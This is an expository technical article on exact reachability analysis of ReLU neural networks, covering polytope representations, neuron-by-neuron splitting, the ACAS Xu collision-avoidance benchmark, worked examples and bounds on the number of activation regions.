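# Exact reachability analysis of neural networks and its parallelisation

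## What the exact output set of a network is

Exact reachability analysis computes every output that a neural network can produce from a given set of inputs. It belongs to formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically instead of testing the system on examples. An input set usually contains infinitely many points, so a network that works well on a large sample can still fail on inputs that were not tested. If every part of the network is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces, an algorithm can compute the output set without omitting any outputs or including points the network cannot produce. That set is then a finite collection of flat-sided bodies, many of which may overlap.

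### Networks, polytopes and the reachable set

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers without loops. Each layer takes a vector z from the layer before it, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to every entry. The entries of Wz + b are the pre-activations, one for each neuron. In a ReLU network the activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is active where its pre-activation is positive and inactive elsewhere. The last layer often has no activation function, so its output is Wz + b.

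The inputs under study form a polytope, which is a bounded convex set with flat sides, such as a convex polygon in the plane or a box in five dimensions. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. If f is the function that the network computes and X is the input polytope, the reachable set is {f(x) : x in X}.

The reachable set is a finite union of polytopes. An activation pattern records whether each ReLU neuron is active or inactive. Under a fixed pattern, every ReLU either copies its pre-activation or outputs zero, so the whole network computes one affine function, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Requiring a neuron to be active, or inactive, then places one linear inequality on the input. The inputs in X that satisfy all these inequalities form a polytope, called the activation region of the pattern. Neighbouring regions can share their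 boundary, because a ReLU with pre-activation zero outputs zero whether it is counted as active or inactive. An affine function maps a polytope to a polytope, so each activation region yields one polytope of outputs, called its output piece. A network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the reachable set is the union of at most 2ⁿ output pieces.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved the same result by induction over the layers, showing that a ReLU layer maps a union of polyhedra to another union of polyhedra. Their test network had three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, giving 2⁴⁹ conceivable activation patterns, and the computed output set consisted of 1,250 polyhedra. They also ran the network on 8,000 grid points and found every output inside the set.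 This kind of check can reveal outputs missing from the set, but only the proof shows that the set contains no points the network never produces.

A small network shows the union at work. Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, use one with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs, and with ReLU on the output layer as well. The hidden neurons compute

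- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 0.5)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

and the outputs are y₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₃ − 0.5) and y₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 0.5). Both inputs range from 0 to 2. Five neurons allow 32 patterns, of which only four occur:

| Activation region | (y₁, y₂) on that region | Output piece |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 | (0, 2x₁ + 1) | segment from (0, 1) to (0, 2) |
| x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | (0, x₁ + x₂ + 2) | segment from (0, 3) to (0, 5) |
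| x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1.5 | (x₂ − x₁ − 1.5, 2x₁ + 1) | triangle (0, 1), (0.5, 1), (0, 2) |
| the rest of the square | (0, 2x₁ + 1) | segment from (0, 1) to (0, 5) |

The union is a triangle with a long thin spike on top. It is not convex: the points (0.5, 1) and (0, 5) both belong to it, but their midpoint (0.25, 3) does not, because y₁ is positive only in the triangle and y₂ never exceeds 2 there. Two of the four pieces also lie entirely inside another one, so the number of pieces can overstate how complicated the set is. (Tran and colleagues print the exact range of y₂ as 1 to 2. Their own sample input (1, 1) gives the output (0, 3), which rules that out, and the correct range is 1 to 5.)

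### Which layers keep the result exact

The argument requires each layer to be affine on each of finitely many polytopes, and quite a few layer types besides ReLU qualify. Fully connected layers without activation, convolutions and average pooling are all affine, since each output is a fixed weighted sum of inputs, possibly plus a constant. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) uses this property. It represents a set of images as a centre image plus a weighted sum of basis images, with linear constraints on the weights. To pass the set through an average pooling layer, the method pools the centre image and each basis image and leaves the constraints unchanged.

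Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a group of entries, is piecewise linear. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) reduces it to ReLU through the identity max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y, which can be nested for larger groups. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) instead cuts the set along the hyperplane where two entries are equal, and on each side drops the entry that cannot be the maximum. Both methods are exact, but a pool of four entries can split a set into up to four pieces, while a single ReLU splits it into at most two.

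The argument fails for sigmoid and tanh, the smooth S-shaped activation functions common in older networks. If a single input t runs from 0 to 1 and feeds two neurons that output sigmoid(t) and sigmoid(2t), the outputs trace a curved arc, which is not a finite union of polytopes. General procedures can decide questions about sets described by formulas in addition, multiplication and order over the real numbers, but they do not cover the sigmoid because it contains an exponential, as *Verisig* (2018) points out.

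For some classes of network, an exact verification algorithm may not exist. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one further activation function is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Tarski asked whether that theory is decidable, and the question is still open according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). Reachability for sigmoid networks does have a weaker guarantee. According to *Verisig*, it is δ-decidable, which means roughly that the problem becomes decidable if every constraint is relaxed by a small rational amount δ.

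The exact polytope methods do not apply to standard transformers because their central operation, softmax attention, can curve the output set in two ways. It turns scores into weights with an exponential, and it multiplies those weights by values that also depend on the input. The multiplication alone can produce a curve, just as the pair (t, t·t) traces a parabola as t varies.

### Exact, sound and complete

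An exact method returns the reachable set. An over-approximation is a simpler set that contains the reachable set and may also contain outputs that never occur. For the small network above, Tran and colleagues also compute an over-approximation that takes little computation, by bounding each neuron separately with an interval, layer by layer. It gives a range of 0 to 2.5 for y₁, whose true maximum is 0.5, and 0 to 5 for y₂.

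Suppose an output is unsafe if y₁ ≥ 1. The exact set does not overlap this region, so the network is safe. The box does overlap it, and we can't tell from the box alone whether the overlap contains real outputs. If the unsafe region were y₁ ≥ 3 instead, the box would be enough to prove the network safe, with much less computation than the exact set requires.

Liu and colleagues define the standard vocabulary for programs that check such properties. A checker is sound if the property holds whenever the checker reports that it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. An over-approximation gives a sound checker but, in general, an incomplete one. An exact set gives a checker that is both sound and complete, provided the computation finishes. Xiang and colleagues mean the same thing when they call their results sound for both "safe" and "unsafe"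 conclusions.

All of this holds in real-number arithmetic. Actual programs mostly use floating-point numbers, and rounding can make a method that is exact in theory inexact in practice. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, warn that rounding can make an unsafe output look unreachable, and they add explicit tolerances to their constraints. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that precise arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating point. Their verification program, also called Reluplex, became a common point of comparison. It uses floating point and measures the accumulated error as it runs, which they concede does not guarantee soundness.

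### The whole set, or one question about it

In this literature, "reachability" can mean computing a network's whole output set or deciding whether any output falls into a particular unsafe set. These two problems take different amounts of work. Lomuscio and Maganti use the second meaning, calling an output set reachable if at least one input leads into it. Xiang and colleagues use the first, as do Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*.

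The exact output set is enough to answer the yes-or-no question of whether any output is unsafe, by intersecting each of its pieces with the unsafe set. The answer alone does not determine the output set. A complete verifier, a program that always settles the yes-or-no question given enough time, can stop at the first unsafe output it finds and can skip large parts of the input set. It gives only one answer, so a new question about the same inputs needs a new run.

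### Two descriptions of a polytope, and linear programs

A computer can store a polytope as the list of linear inequalities that bound it, Cx ≤ d, which is the H-representation (H for half-space). It can also store the list of corners, or vertices, which is the V-representation. The polytope is then the smallest convex set that contains them. Both carry the same information, but their sizes can differ enormously. A box in k dimensions has 2k sides, each described by one inequality, and 2ᵏ vertices. With five inputs, that makes 10 inequalities and 32 vertices. With one input for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image, it makes 1,568 inequalities and 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices. Other polytopes can have far more sides than vertices. For example, the one with vertices at +1 and −1 on each axis has 2k vertices and 2ᵏ sides.

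The layers of a ReLU network alternate between affine maps and cuts by hyperplanes, and each representation makes only one of these operations easy. An affine map is easy to apply to vertices, since one maps each vertex and takes the convex hull of the results. It is awkward to apply to inequalities unless the matrix is invertible, and the matrix that sets a neuron to zero is not. A cut is easy to apply to inequalities because it adds one row to the list. It is harder to apply to vertices because the new vertices appear where edges cross the hyperplane, and a list of vertices does not record which pairs form an edge.

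An algorithm may therefore convert sets back and forth between inequalities and vertices. Going from inequalities to vertices is called vertex enumeration, and the reverse is called facet enumeration. Both are computationally demanding, partly because the output can be exponentially larger than the input. Yang and colleagues cite this constant switching as one reason the method of Xiang and colleagues is inefficient. Much of the later work tries to avoid these conversions.

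The other recurring tool is the linear program (LP), the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function under linear inequalities. Solving an LP shows whether a list of inequalities has a solution, and so whether a candidate region is empty. Two LPs give the smallest and largest pre-activation of a neuron over a polytope. If the smallest is above zero, the neuron is always active there, and if the largest is below zero, it is always inactive. Otherwise the analysis has to cut the polytope in two. In the small example, the first hidden neuron needs no cut because its pre-activation, 2x₁ + 0.5, is never below 0.5. Good LP solvers work directly on the H-representation and solve each LP quickly, but exact methods may need to solve a great many.

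### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Most experiments on exact analysis use the ACAS Xu networks, which Katz and colleagues introduced as a verification case study. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives horizontal turning advice. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. They were concerned that this was too large for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with neural networks. An early prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks take less than 3 MB.

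Every network has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder,
- the angle to the intruder,
- the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft,
- the own speed,
- the intruder's speed.

Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each follow, 300 neurons in all. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score marks the recommended action. Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties, and later experiments mostly use the first four. Distances below are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians.

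| Property | Situation | Input bounds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | distance ≥ 55,947.691; own speed ≥ 1,145; intruder speed ≤ 60 | the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 |
| 2 | As in Property 1 | as in Property 1 | "clear of conflict" does not have the highest score, so it is never the worst action |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | distance 1,500 to 1,800; angle −0.06 to 0.06; heading ≥ 3.10; own speed ≥ 980; intruder speed ≥ 960 | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so it is never the advice |
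| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower | distance and angle as in Property 3; heading = 0; own speed ≥ 1,000; intruder speed 700 to 800 | as in Property 3 |

Each input set is a box, and each requirement is a few linear inequalities on the scores, so the benchmark fits the polytope framework directly. The boxes differ greatly in size. Properties 1 and 2 let both angles range over the full circle, while Properties 3 and 4 confine the intruder to a narrow wedge ahead. Property 4 also fixes the heading, which leaves only four dimensions. Running times differ accordingly.

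A violation in this benchmark is not always a defect. Katz and colleagues checked Property 2 on 36 networks and found violations in 35. They report that these violations were later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

Comparisons between papers also need some care. Katz and colleagues left three networks out of their tests of Properties 3 and 4, whereas Yang and colleagues tested all four properties on all 45 networks and report three violations each for Properties 3 and 4. One figure in Yang and colleagues' paper is labelled "Property 4" but uses headings between 3.1 and 3.14, which describe an approaching intruder, while Property 4 concerns a departing one.

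## Splitting the input set neuron by neuron

The 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, far too many to try one by one. Exact methods instead send the input set through the network layer by layer to find the patterns that occur. At each layer they apply the affine map Wz + b to the set. Then, for each neuron in turn, they test whether the hyperplane where its pre-activation is zero cuts through the set, and split the set there if it does. The part where the neuron is active stays unchanged, while the inactive part is projected onto the hyperplane because the ReLU sets that coordinate to zero. All the resulting pieces enter the next layer, and the union of the pieces that leave the last layer is the reachable set.

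### All sign patterns of a layer at once

The 2017 method of Xiang and colleagues does not yet go neuron by neuron. It handles a whole layer in one step. For a layer of n neurons, it runs through all 2ⁿ ways of declaring each neuron active or inactive. It writes each choice as a diagonal matrix P, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one, so that multiplying by P keeps the active coordinates and sets the others to zero. For a polytope arriving at the layer, the inputs x that belong to a given P are those that satisfy

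- the inequalities of the arriving polytope,
- P(Wx + b) ≥ 0, so that no active neuron has a negative pre-activation,
- (I − P)(Wx + b) ≤ 0, where I is the identity matrix, so that no inactive neuron has a positive one.

If no x satisfies all three, the method drops the pattern. Otherwise the pattern contributes the image of these inputs under P(Wx + b). When every neuron is active, that is the plain affine image. When every neuron is inactive, it is a single point, the origin. (The printed formulas for the mixed patterns leave out the multiplication by P, which would allow negative values in the output of a ReLU layer. Liu and colleagues restate the method with the multiplication in place.)

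This works on a small network. In the test network of Xiang and colleagues, a layer of seven neurons has 128 patterns to examine for each arriving polytope, and the first layer produced only 20 polytopes. Computing all 1,250 pieces of the output set took 1,238 seconds on a personal computer without parallel computing. With 50 neurons in a layer, as in ACAS Xu, the method would have to examine about 10¹⁵ patterns for each arriving polytope, even if only a few were non-empty.

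### One neuron at a time

Tran and colleagues replace this enumeration with an operation called stepReLU, which deals with a single neuron. Let S be a polytope of pre-activation vectors z, and let i be the neuron in question. The operation does the following:

1. It cuts S into Z₁, where zᵢ ≥ 0, and Z₂, where zᵢ < 0.
2. It sets zᵢ to zero throughout Z₂, which gives a flattened set Z₂′.
3. It returns Z₁ and Z₂′.

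A layer of n neurons needs n such steps, and each step acts on every piece produced by the previous steps. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and its input set is a polygon around the origin. The first step projects everything left of the vertical axis onto that axis, and the second projects everything below the horizontal axis onto the horizontal axis. The part of the polygon in the upper right quadrant doesn't move. The order of the neurons affects the intermediate pieces but not the final set, because each step changes only its own coordinate.

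Many neurons need no cut. Before processing a layer, the method solves two linear programs per coordinate to bound its values over the incoming polytope. It skips neurons that are always active there and sets the coordinates of those that are always inactive to zero. (The published pseudocode requires a negative minimum and a maximum "≤ 0" for a cut, but the second sign should be ≥.) In six runs on ACAS Xu networks with Properties 3 and 4, this step saved between 436 and 6,599 stepReLU operations, and the final sets had between 16 and 345 polytopes. The paper does not report how many operations remained, so we can't tell what share was saved.

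The saving over the 2017 enumeration is easier to bound. If a layer of n neurons splits a polytope into p pieces, and the method drops only empty pieces, the number of pieces never falls from one neuron to the next. The method therefore tests at most p pieces at each neuron, and at most n·p in the whole layer. In the first layer of the network above, which produces 20 pieces, it tests at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 20 and 20 pieces at successive neurons. That makes at most 71 tests, compared with 128 patterns for the enumeration. The difference is small here, but a layer of 50 neurons that produces 1,000 pieces needs at most 50,000 tests, compared with about 10¹⁵ patterns.

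Tran and colleagues say the main difference from the earlier method is that a sequence of stepReLU operations runs more efficiently on parallel hardware. For wide layers, I think the number of tests matters far more, because no realistic number of processors could make up for a ten-billion-fold difference.

The method also saves work by deleting the flattened part Z₂′ when it lies entirely inside Z₁. This does not change the output set, because the rest of the network maps each point of Z₂′ to the same output whether the point belongs to one piece or to two. It does lose information about the inputs, as the worked example below shows.

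The individual operations still take a lot of computation. Later layers have more polytopes to process, and each cut adds an inequality that makes them more complicated. Tran and colleagues report that the last two layers usually take more than half of the total time. A program that stores its polytopes as inequalities also has to convert them to vertices and back for each affine map. In *NNV*, which describes the verification toolbox of that name, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the polytope version ran out of time on most of the ACAS Xu networks. With star sets, which need little computation for affine maps, the same sequence of stepReLU operations finished on all 45 networks for Properties 3 and 4. Starting from the vertices also avoids part of the conversion, and *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023)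 presents an exact algorithm that takes its input set in that form.

### Carrying the affine map along

So far the pieces have moved through the network and left the input space behind. Yang and colleagues keep them where they started. For each piece they store a region R of the original input set, together with a matrix M and a vector d such that the piece consists of the points Mx + d for x in R. At the start, R is the whole input polytope, M is the identity matrix and d is zero. Three rules then cover everything that a network of ReLU layers can do:

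- **Affine map.** M becomes WM, and d becomes Wd + b. The region stays the same.
- **Inactive neuron i.** Row i of M and entry i of d become zero. The region stays the same.
- **Cut.** R splits into two regions, and each inherits M and d. On the inactive side, row i and entry i then become zero.

To make a cut, the method needs to know where the neuron's hyperplane runs in the input space. Let y = Mx + d be the values that arrive at some later layer, and let a neuron there have the weights a and the bias c. Its pre-activation is zero on the hyperplane a·y + c = 0. Substituting for y gives

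a·(Mx + d) + c = (aM)x + (a·d + c) = 0,

which is a hyperplane in the input space, with aM as its coefficients and a·d + c as its constant. This is the pull-back of the neuron's hyperplane. Nothing has to be solved or inverted to obtain it: once the program has applied the layer's affine map to M and d, the pull-back for neuron i consists of row i of the new M and entry i of the new d. If aM happens to be zero, the pre-activation is constant on the region, and the sign of a·d + c settles the matter without a cut.

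In an ACAS Xu network, the moving pieces have at most five dimensions but are in a 50-dimensional space, whereas the regions stay in the five-dimensional input space through every layer. Flattening a piece, which is awkward when it is stored as a list of inequalities, now just means writing zeros into a matrix. The only remaining geometric operation is cutting a region with a hyperplane, and methods differ mainly in how they do this.

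Yang and colleagues decide whether to cut a region by evaluating the pulled-back expression at its vertices. If some values are positive and others negative, the hyperplane cuts the region. If no values are negative, the neuron is active on the whole region, and if none are positive, it is inactive. This rule leaves a region whole when it only touches the hyperplane, since cutting it would split off a piece with no volume.

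The result is exact because, after every step, the regions cover the whole input set, they overlap at most along their boundaries, and on each region M and d give the true values of all neurons processed so far. Each of the three rules preserves these properties, so they still hold at the output. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, prove this by induction for a recursive version of the procedure. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a theorem to the same effect. According to the paper, the verification literature mostly uses this result without stating it.

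The recursive version follows one region through all the remaining layers before it turns to the next. At each layer it lists the sign patterns again, but it drops a region as soon as its inequalities contradict each other, which rules out all the later patterns that would have built on it. It also solves two linear programs per neuron over the entire input box to find neurons whose sign is fixed. This misses neurons that take both signs on the box but only one on the current region, so the test for emptiness has to handle those. Tran and colleagues compute their bounds over each polytope that arrives at a layer, which is tighter. Yang and colleagues test every current region at every neuron, which is tighter still but requires more tests. These choices all give the same reachable set and differ only in how much work they waste.

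Preto and Finger also use the truncated identity max(0, min(1, x)) as an output activation instead of a ReLU. This function has kinks at 0 and 1, so their procedure pulls back two parallel hyperplanes for each such neuron and obtains up to three parts instead of two, but is otherwise unchanged.

Merging the parts would destroy exactness. Liu and colleagues describe Ai2, which splits the set at each layer in much the same way but then covers all the parts with one simple shape, such as a box. The number of shapes stays constant, but the result is an over-approximation. Tran and colleagues offer a compromise. Their program splits exactly until the number of polytopes exceeds a limit set by the user, then merges them into that many boxes and bounds the remaining layers by intervals. They say that using intervals for the last layer alone usually cuts the running time by about 30% and still gives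 the right range for each output. However, this loses the shape of the set, and a safety property that involves several outputs may depend on that shape.

### A worked example

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and three hidden neurons

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₂)

followed by two outputs without activation, y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃. Three neurons allow eight patterns.

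The first affine map gives M the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and d = (0, 0, 0). The region is still the whole square. For the first neuron, the first row of M gives the line x₁ = 0, which cuts the square into left and right halves. M stays the same in the right half, but its first row becomes (0, 0) in the left half.

The second neuron has the row (−1, 0), so its pre-activation is −x₁. On the right half this ranges from −1 to 0, so the neuron is inactive and the second row becomes (0, 0). On the left half it ranges from 0 to 1, so the row stays unchanged. Neither half needs a cut. The third neuron has the row (0, 1), and the line x₂ = 0 cuts both halves. In total, the procedure makes five tests and three cuts and ends with four regions.

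It remains to multiply by the weights of the output layer, which have the rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). In the upper right region, for instance, the hidden layer left M with the rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The product has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), so y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁ + x₂. The four results are:

| Region | Active neurons | (y₁, y₂) | Output piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | h₁, h₃ | (x₁, x₁ + x₂) | parallelogram (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1) |
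| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | h₂, h₃ | (x₁, x₂ − x₁) | parallelogram (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, 2), (0, 1) |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | h₁ | (x₁, x₁) | segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | h₂ | (x₁, −x₁) | segment from (0, 0) to (−1, 1) |

The other four patterns require h₁ and h₂ to be both active or both inactive. Since their pre-activations are x₁ and −x₁, that can happen only on the line x₁ = 0, where the regions already meet. The code Liu and colleagues print for the 2017 method would keep these four as well, at least in exact arithmetic, because it checks only whether a set is empty, and a line segment is not empty. The output set would still be right but would consist of eight pieces instead of four.

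The two segments are the lower edges of the two parallelograms, so the parallelograms alone make up the reachable set. It is a V-shaped band:

|y₁| ≤ 1 and |y₁| ≤ y₂ ≤ |y₁| + 1.

The band is not convex. It contains (−1, 2) and (1, 2), but not the point (0, 2) halfway between them.

In this example, an output is unsafe if |y₁| ≤ 0.25 and y₂ ≥ 1.5. In the band, y₂ is at most 1.25 when |y₁| ≤ 0.25, so the network never produces an unsafe output. No method that encloses the outputs in a single convex set can prove this. The unsafe point (0, 1.5) lies halfway between the outputs (−1, 1.5) and (1, 1.5), so every convex set that contains the outputs also contains this point. This applies to the convex hull and to the bounding box, in which y₁ runs from −1 to 1 and y₂ from 0 to 2. Bounding each neuron separately gives an even looser bound, y₂ ≤ 3, because it doesn't use the fact that h₁ and h₂ are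 never both positive.

The pull-back gives the same result in the input space, without computing the output pieces. In the upper right region, the conditions y₁ ≤ 0.25 and y₂ ≥ 1.5 become x₁ ≤ 0.25 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. Together they imply x₂ ≥ 1.25, which is outside the square. The upper left region is ruled out by symmetry. In the two lower regions, the second condition requires x₁ ≥ 1.5 or x₁ ≤ −1.5, which is also outside the square.

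When a violation exists, the same calculation gives all the inputs that cause it. If every output with y₂ ≥ 1.5 counted as unsafe, the upper right region would contribute the triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), and the upper left region would contribute its mirror image. Yang and colleagues did this for Property 2 on one of the ACAS Xu networks and obtained a union of 104 polytopes that contains all the inputs in the set that violate the property, and no others.

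Deleting subsets also causes trouble when the regions are used this way. At the third neuron, the flattened lower part of each half lies inside the upper part, so stepReLU would delete both of the pieces that later become segments. The band would stay complete, but some of the inputs that produce it would be lost. Of the inputs that give y₂ ≤ 0.25, the upper regions contain a triangle with area 0.0625, and the lower regions contain a strip with area 0.5. A program that had deleted the lower pieces would correctly report that such outputs exist, but it would miss eight ninths of the inputs that cause them.

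The regions also show how the inputs are spread over the outputs, which cannot be seen from the band alone. If the inputs are uniformly distributed over the square, half of them fall into the lower regions, so half of the probability lies on the two thin segments at the bottom edge of the band. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) builds on the same kind of decomposition. It intersects each region with half-spaces and uses the region's affine map to compute how probable the outputs are.

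### Boundaries that bend

In the first hidden layer every neuron has one hyperplane, and it runs straight through the whole input set. This stops being true in the second layer. Add to the example a neuron ReLU(y₂ − 1), which in terms of the hidden layer is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 1). For the pull-back, a = (0, 1) and c = −1, and M is different in each region:

| Region | Pre-activation y₂ − 1 | Range | Effect |
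|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 to 1 | cut from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | x₂ − x₁ − 1 | −1 to 1 | cut from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − 1 | −1 to 0 | no cut, inactive |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −x₁ − 1 | −1 to 0 | no cut, inactive |

The neuron splits two of the four regions and leaves the other two whole, giving six regions. Its boundary consists of two line segments, one from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and one from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The neuron is active above this boundary and inactive below it, and no single straight line could separate those two sets of inputs. The segments meet at (0, 1) because the network function is continuous, so the two affine expressions agree on the line x₁ = 0, the border between their regions.

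In the lower regions, the pre-activation reaches zero only along the left and right sides of the square, so the neuron does not cut these regions. If the inputs ranged from −2 to 2, the lines x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 would run through the interior of the lower regions, and the neuron would cut all four regions. Whether a neuron cuts a region therefore depends on the input set as well as the weights.

*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) calls this kind of boundary a bent hyperplane, and likewise explains that it bends because a neuron in the second layer is a different affine function on each cell created by the first layer. An example in *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) has two first-layer neurons with pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and a third neuron that adds their outputs and subtracts 1. The third neuron's boundary consists of a vertical segment at x₁ = 0.5 and two slanted rays that start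 at its ends. Seven of the eight patterns occur. The third neuron cannot be active while the first two are inactive, because its pre-activation is then constantly −1, which is the case aM = 0 from above.

Because of the bends, an exact method can't compute one hyperplane per neuron in advance and cut the input set with all of them. It has to pull each neuron back separately for every region that exists when it reaches that neuron. The work for one neuron therefore grows with the number of regions that earlier neurons have produced, even if the reachable set is simple. If ReLU(y₂ − 1) were the only output of the example network, two of the six regions would map to the interval from 0 to 1 and the other four to the single point 0, so the reachable set would be just the interval from 0 to 1.

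## How many regions arise and why the worst case is exponential

A method that lists activation regions one by one takes at least as many steps as there are regions, however it stores them. Below, m is the number of ReLU neurons in the whole network, n the number in one layer, and d the number of inputs.

### Bounds from the architecture

Some networks with m ReLU neurons reach the limit of 2ᵐ activation regions, one for each activation pattern. For example, if a layer has one neuron ReLU(xᵢ) for each of m inputs, and the inputs range independently from −1 to 1, every combination of signs occurs.

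That example needs as many inputs as neurons. With fewer inputs, geometry rules out most patterns. In a single layer, each neuron contributes one hyperplane, and the regions are the parts into which the hyperplanes cut the input space. Let r(n, d) be the largest possible number of parts. The n-th hyperplane splits every part it passes through. It is itself a space of dimension d − 1, which the other n − 1 hyperplanes cut into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one existing part. Therefore

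r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1).

Without any hyperplanes there is one part, and the recurrence then gives

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Three lines in the plane, for example, make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 parts. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that randomly chosen hyperplanes reach this number exactly, and that it is close to nᵈ/d! when n is much larger than d. Parallel hyperplanes give fewer parts.

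The first layer of an ACAS Xu network has n = 50 and d = 5, so it creates at most

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936

regions. It has about 10¹⁵ patterns, so at most one pattern in 475 million can occur. The bound depends strongly on the number of inputs:

| Inputs d | Most regions from one layer of 50 neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 4 | 251,176 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
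| 10 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 or more | 2⁵⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

### How depth multiplies regions

A neuron in a later layer can cut more regions than a hyperplane could, because its boundary can bend. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) draw a network with two inputs whose three first-layer neurons create seven regions. The boundary of a single second-layer neuron forms a closed ring through six of them and splits each in two, for a total of 13. A fourth line could have crossed at most four regions, for a total of 11.

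Within each region created by the earlier layers, the next layer acts like a first layer with n ordinary hyperplanes, so it can cut the region into up to r(n, d) parts. The bounds for the layers therefore multiply. For the six layers of an ACAS Xu network, the product is 2,369,936⁶, or about 10³⁸. This is far below 2³⁰⁰, which is about 10⁹⁰, but it is still too many regions to list.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a ReLU network has at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯ affine pieces along a straight line through the input space, where nᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i. This bound is 301 for a single layer of 300 neurons, but 51⁶, or about 17.6 billion, when the same number of neurons is split into six layers of 50.

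A small construction shows where such numbers come from. Let one input t range from 0 to 1, and let a layer of two neurons compute

g(t) = 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 0.5).

This function rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the right half, so it folds the interval in the middle and stretches it to its original length. If a second copy of the layer follows, its cut at 0.5 becomes two cuts in the input, at 0.25 and 0.75, because the first copy maps both points to 0.5. Each further copy doubles the number of regions. Ten copies use 20 neurons and create 1,024 regions, while 20 neurons in one layer create at most 21.

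Each of these 1,024 regions maps onto the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the reachable set is just that interval. But an exact method that lists regions would compute it 1,024 times.

### The average over random weights

The folding construction needs carefully matched weights. Hanin and Rolnick ask how many regions a network has on average if its weights and biases are random. They prove that, for a large enough cube in the input space and m ≥ d, the expected number of regions in the cube divided by the cube's volume is at most

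(T·m)ᵈ/d!,

where T is a constant. The formula contains the total number of neurons but not the number of layers. On this measure, depth doesn't multiply regions at all.

Their explanation starts with a network with one input. A new region begins wherever a neuron's pre-activation crosses zero, so the network has many regions only if neurons switch on and off repeatedly. With a random bias, a neuron does this only if its pre-activation swings up and down over a wide range, which requires steep slopes. If the slopes are moderate, each neuron switches only a few times per unit of length, and the number of regions grows in proportion to m. With d inputs, the same reasoning gives growth like mᵈ.

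The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The weights have a probability density, so no exact coincidences between them occur.
- The biases also have a density, even once the weights and the other biases are known.
- The slopes of all neurons stay below a common bound on average.
- The density of the biases is bounded, so they do not crowd around particular values.

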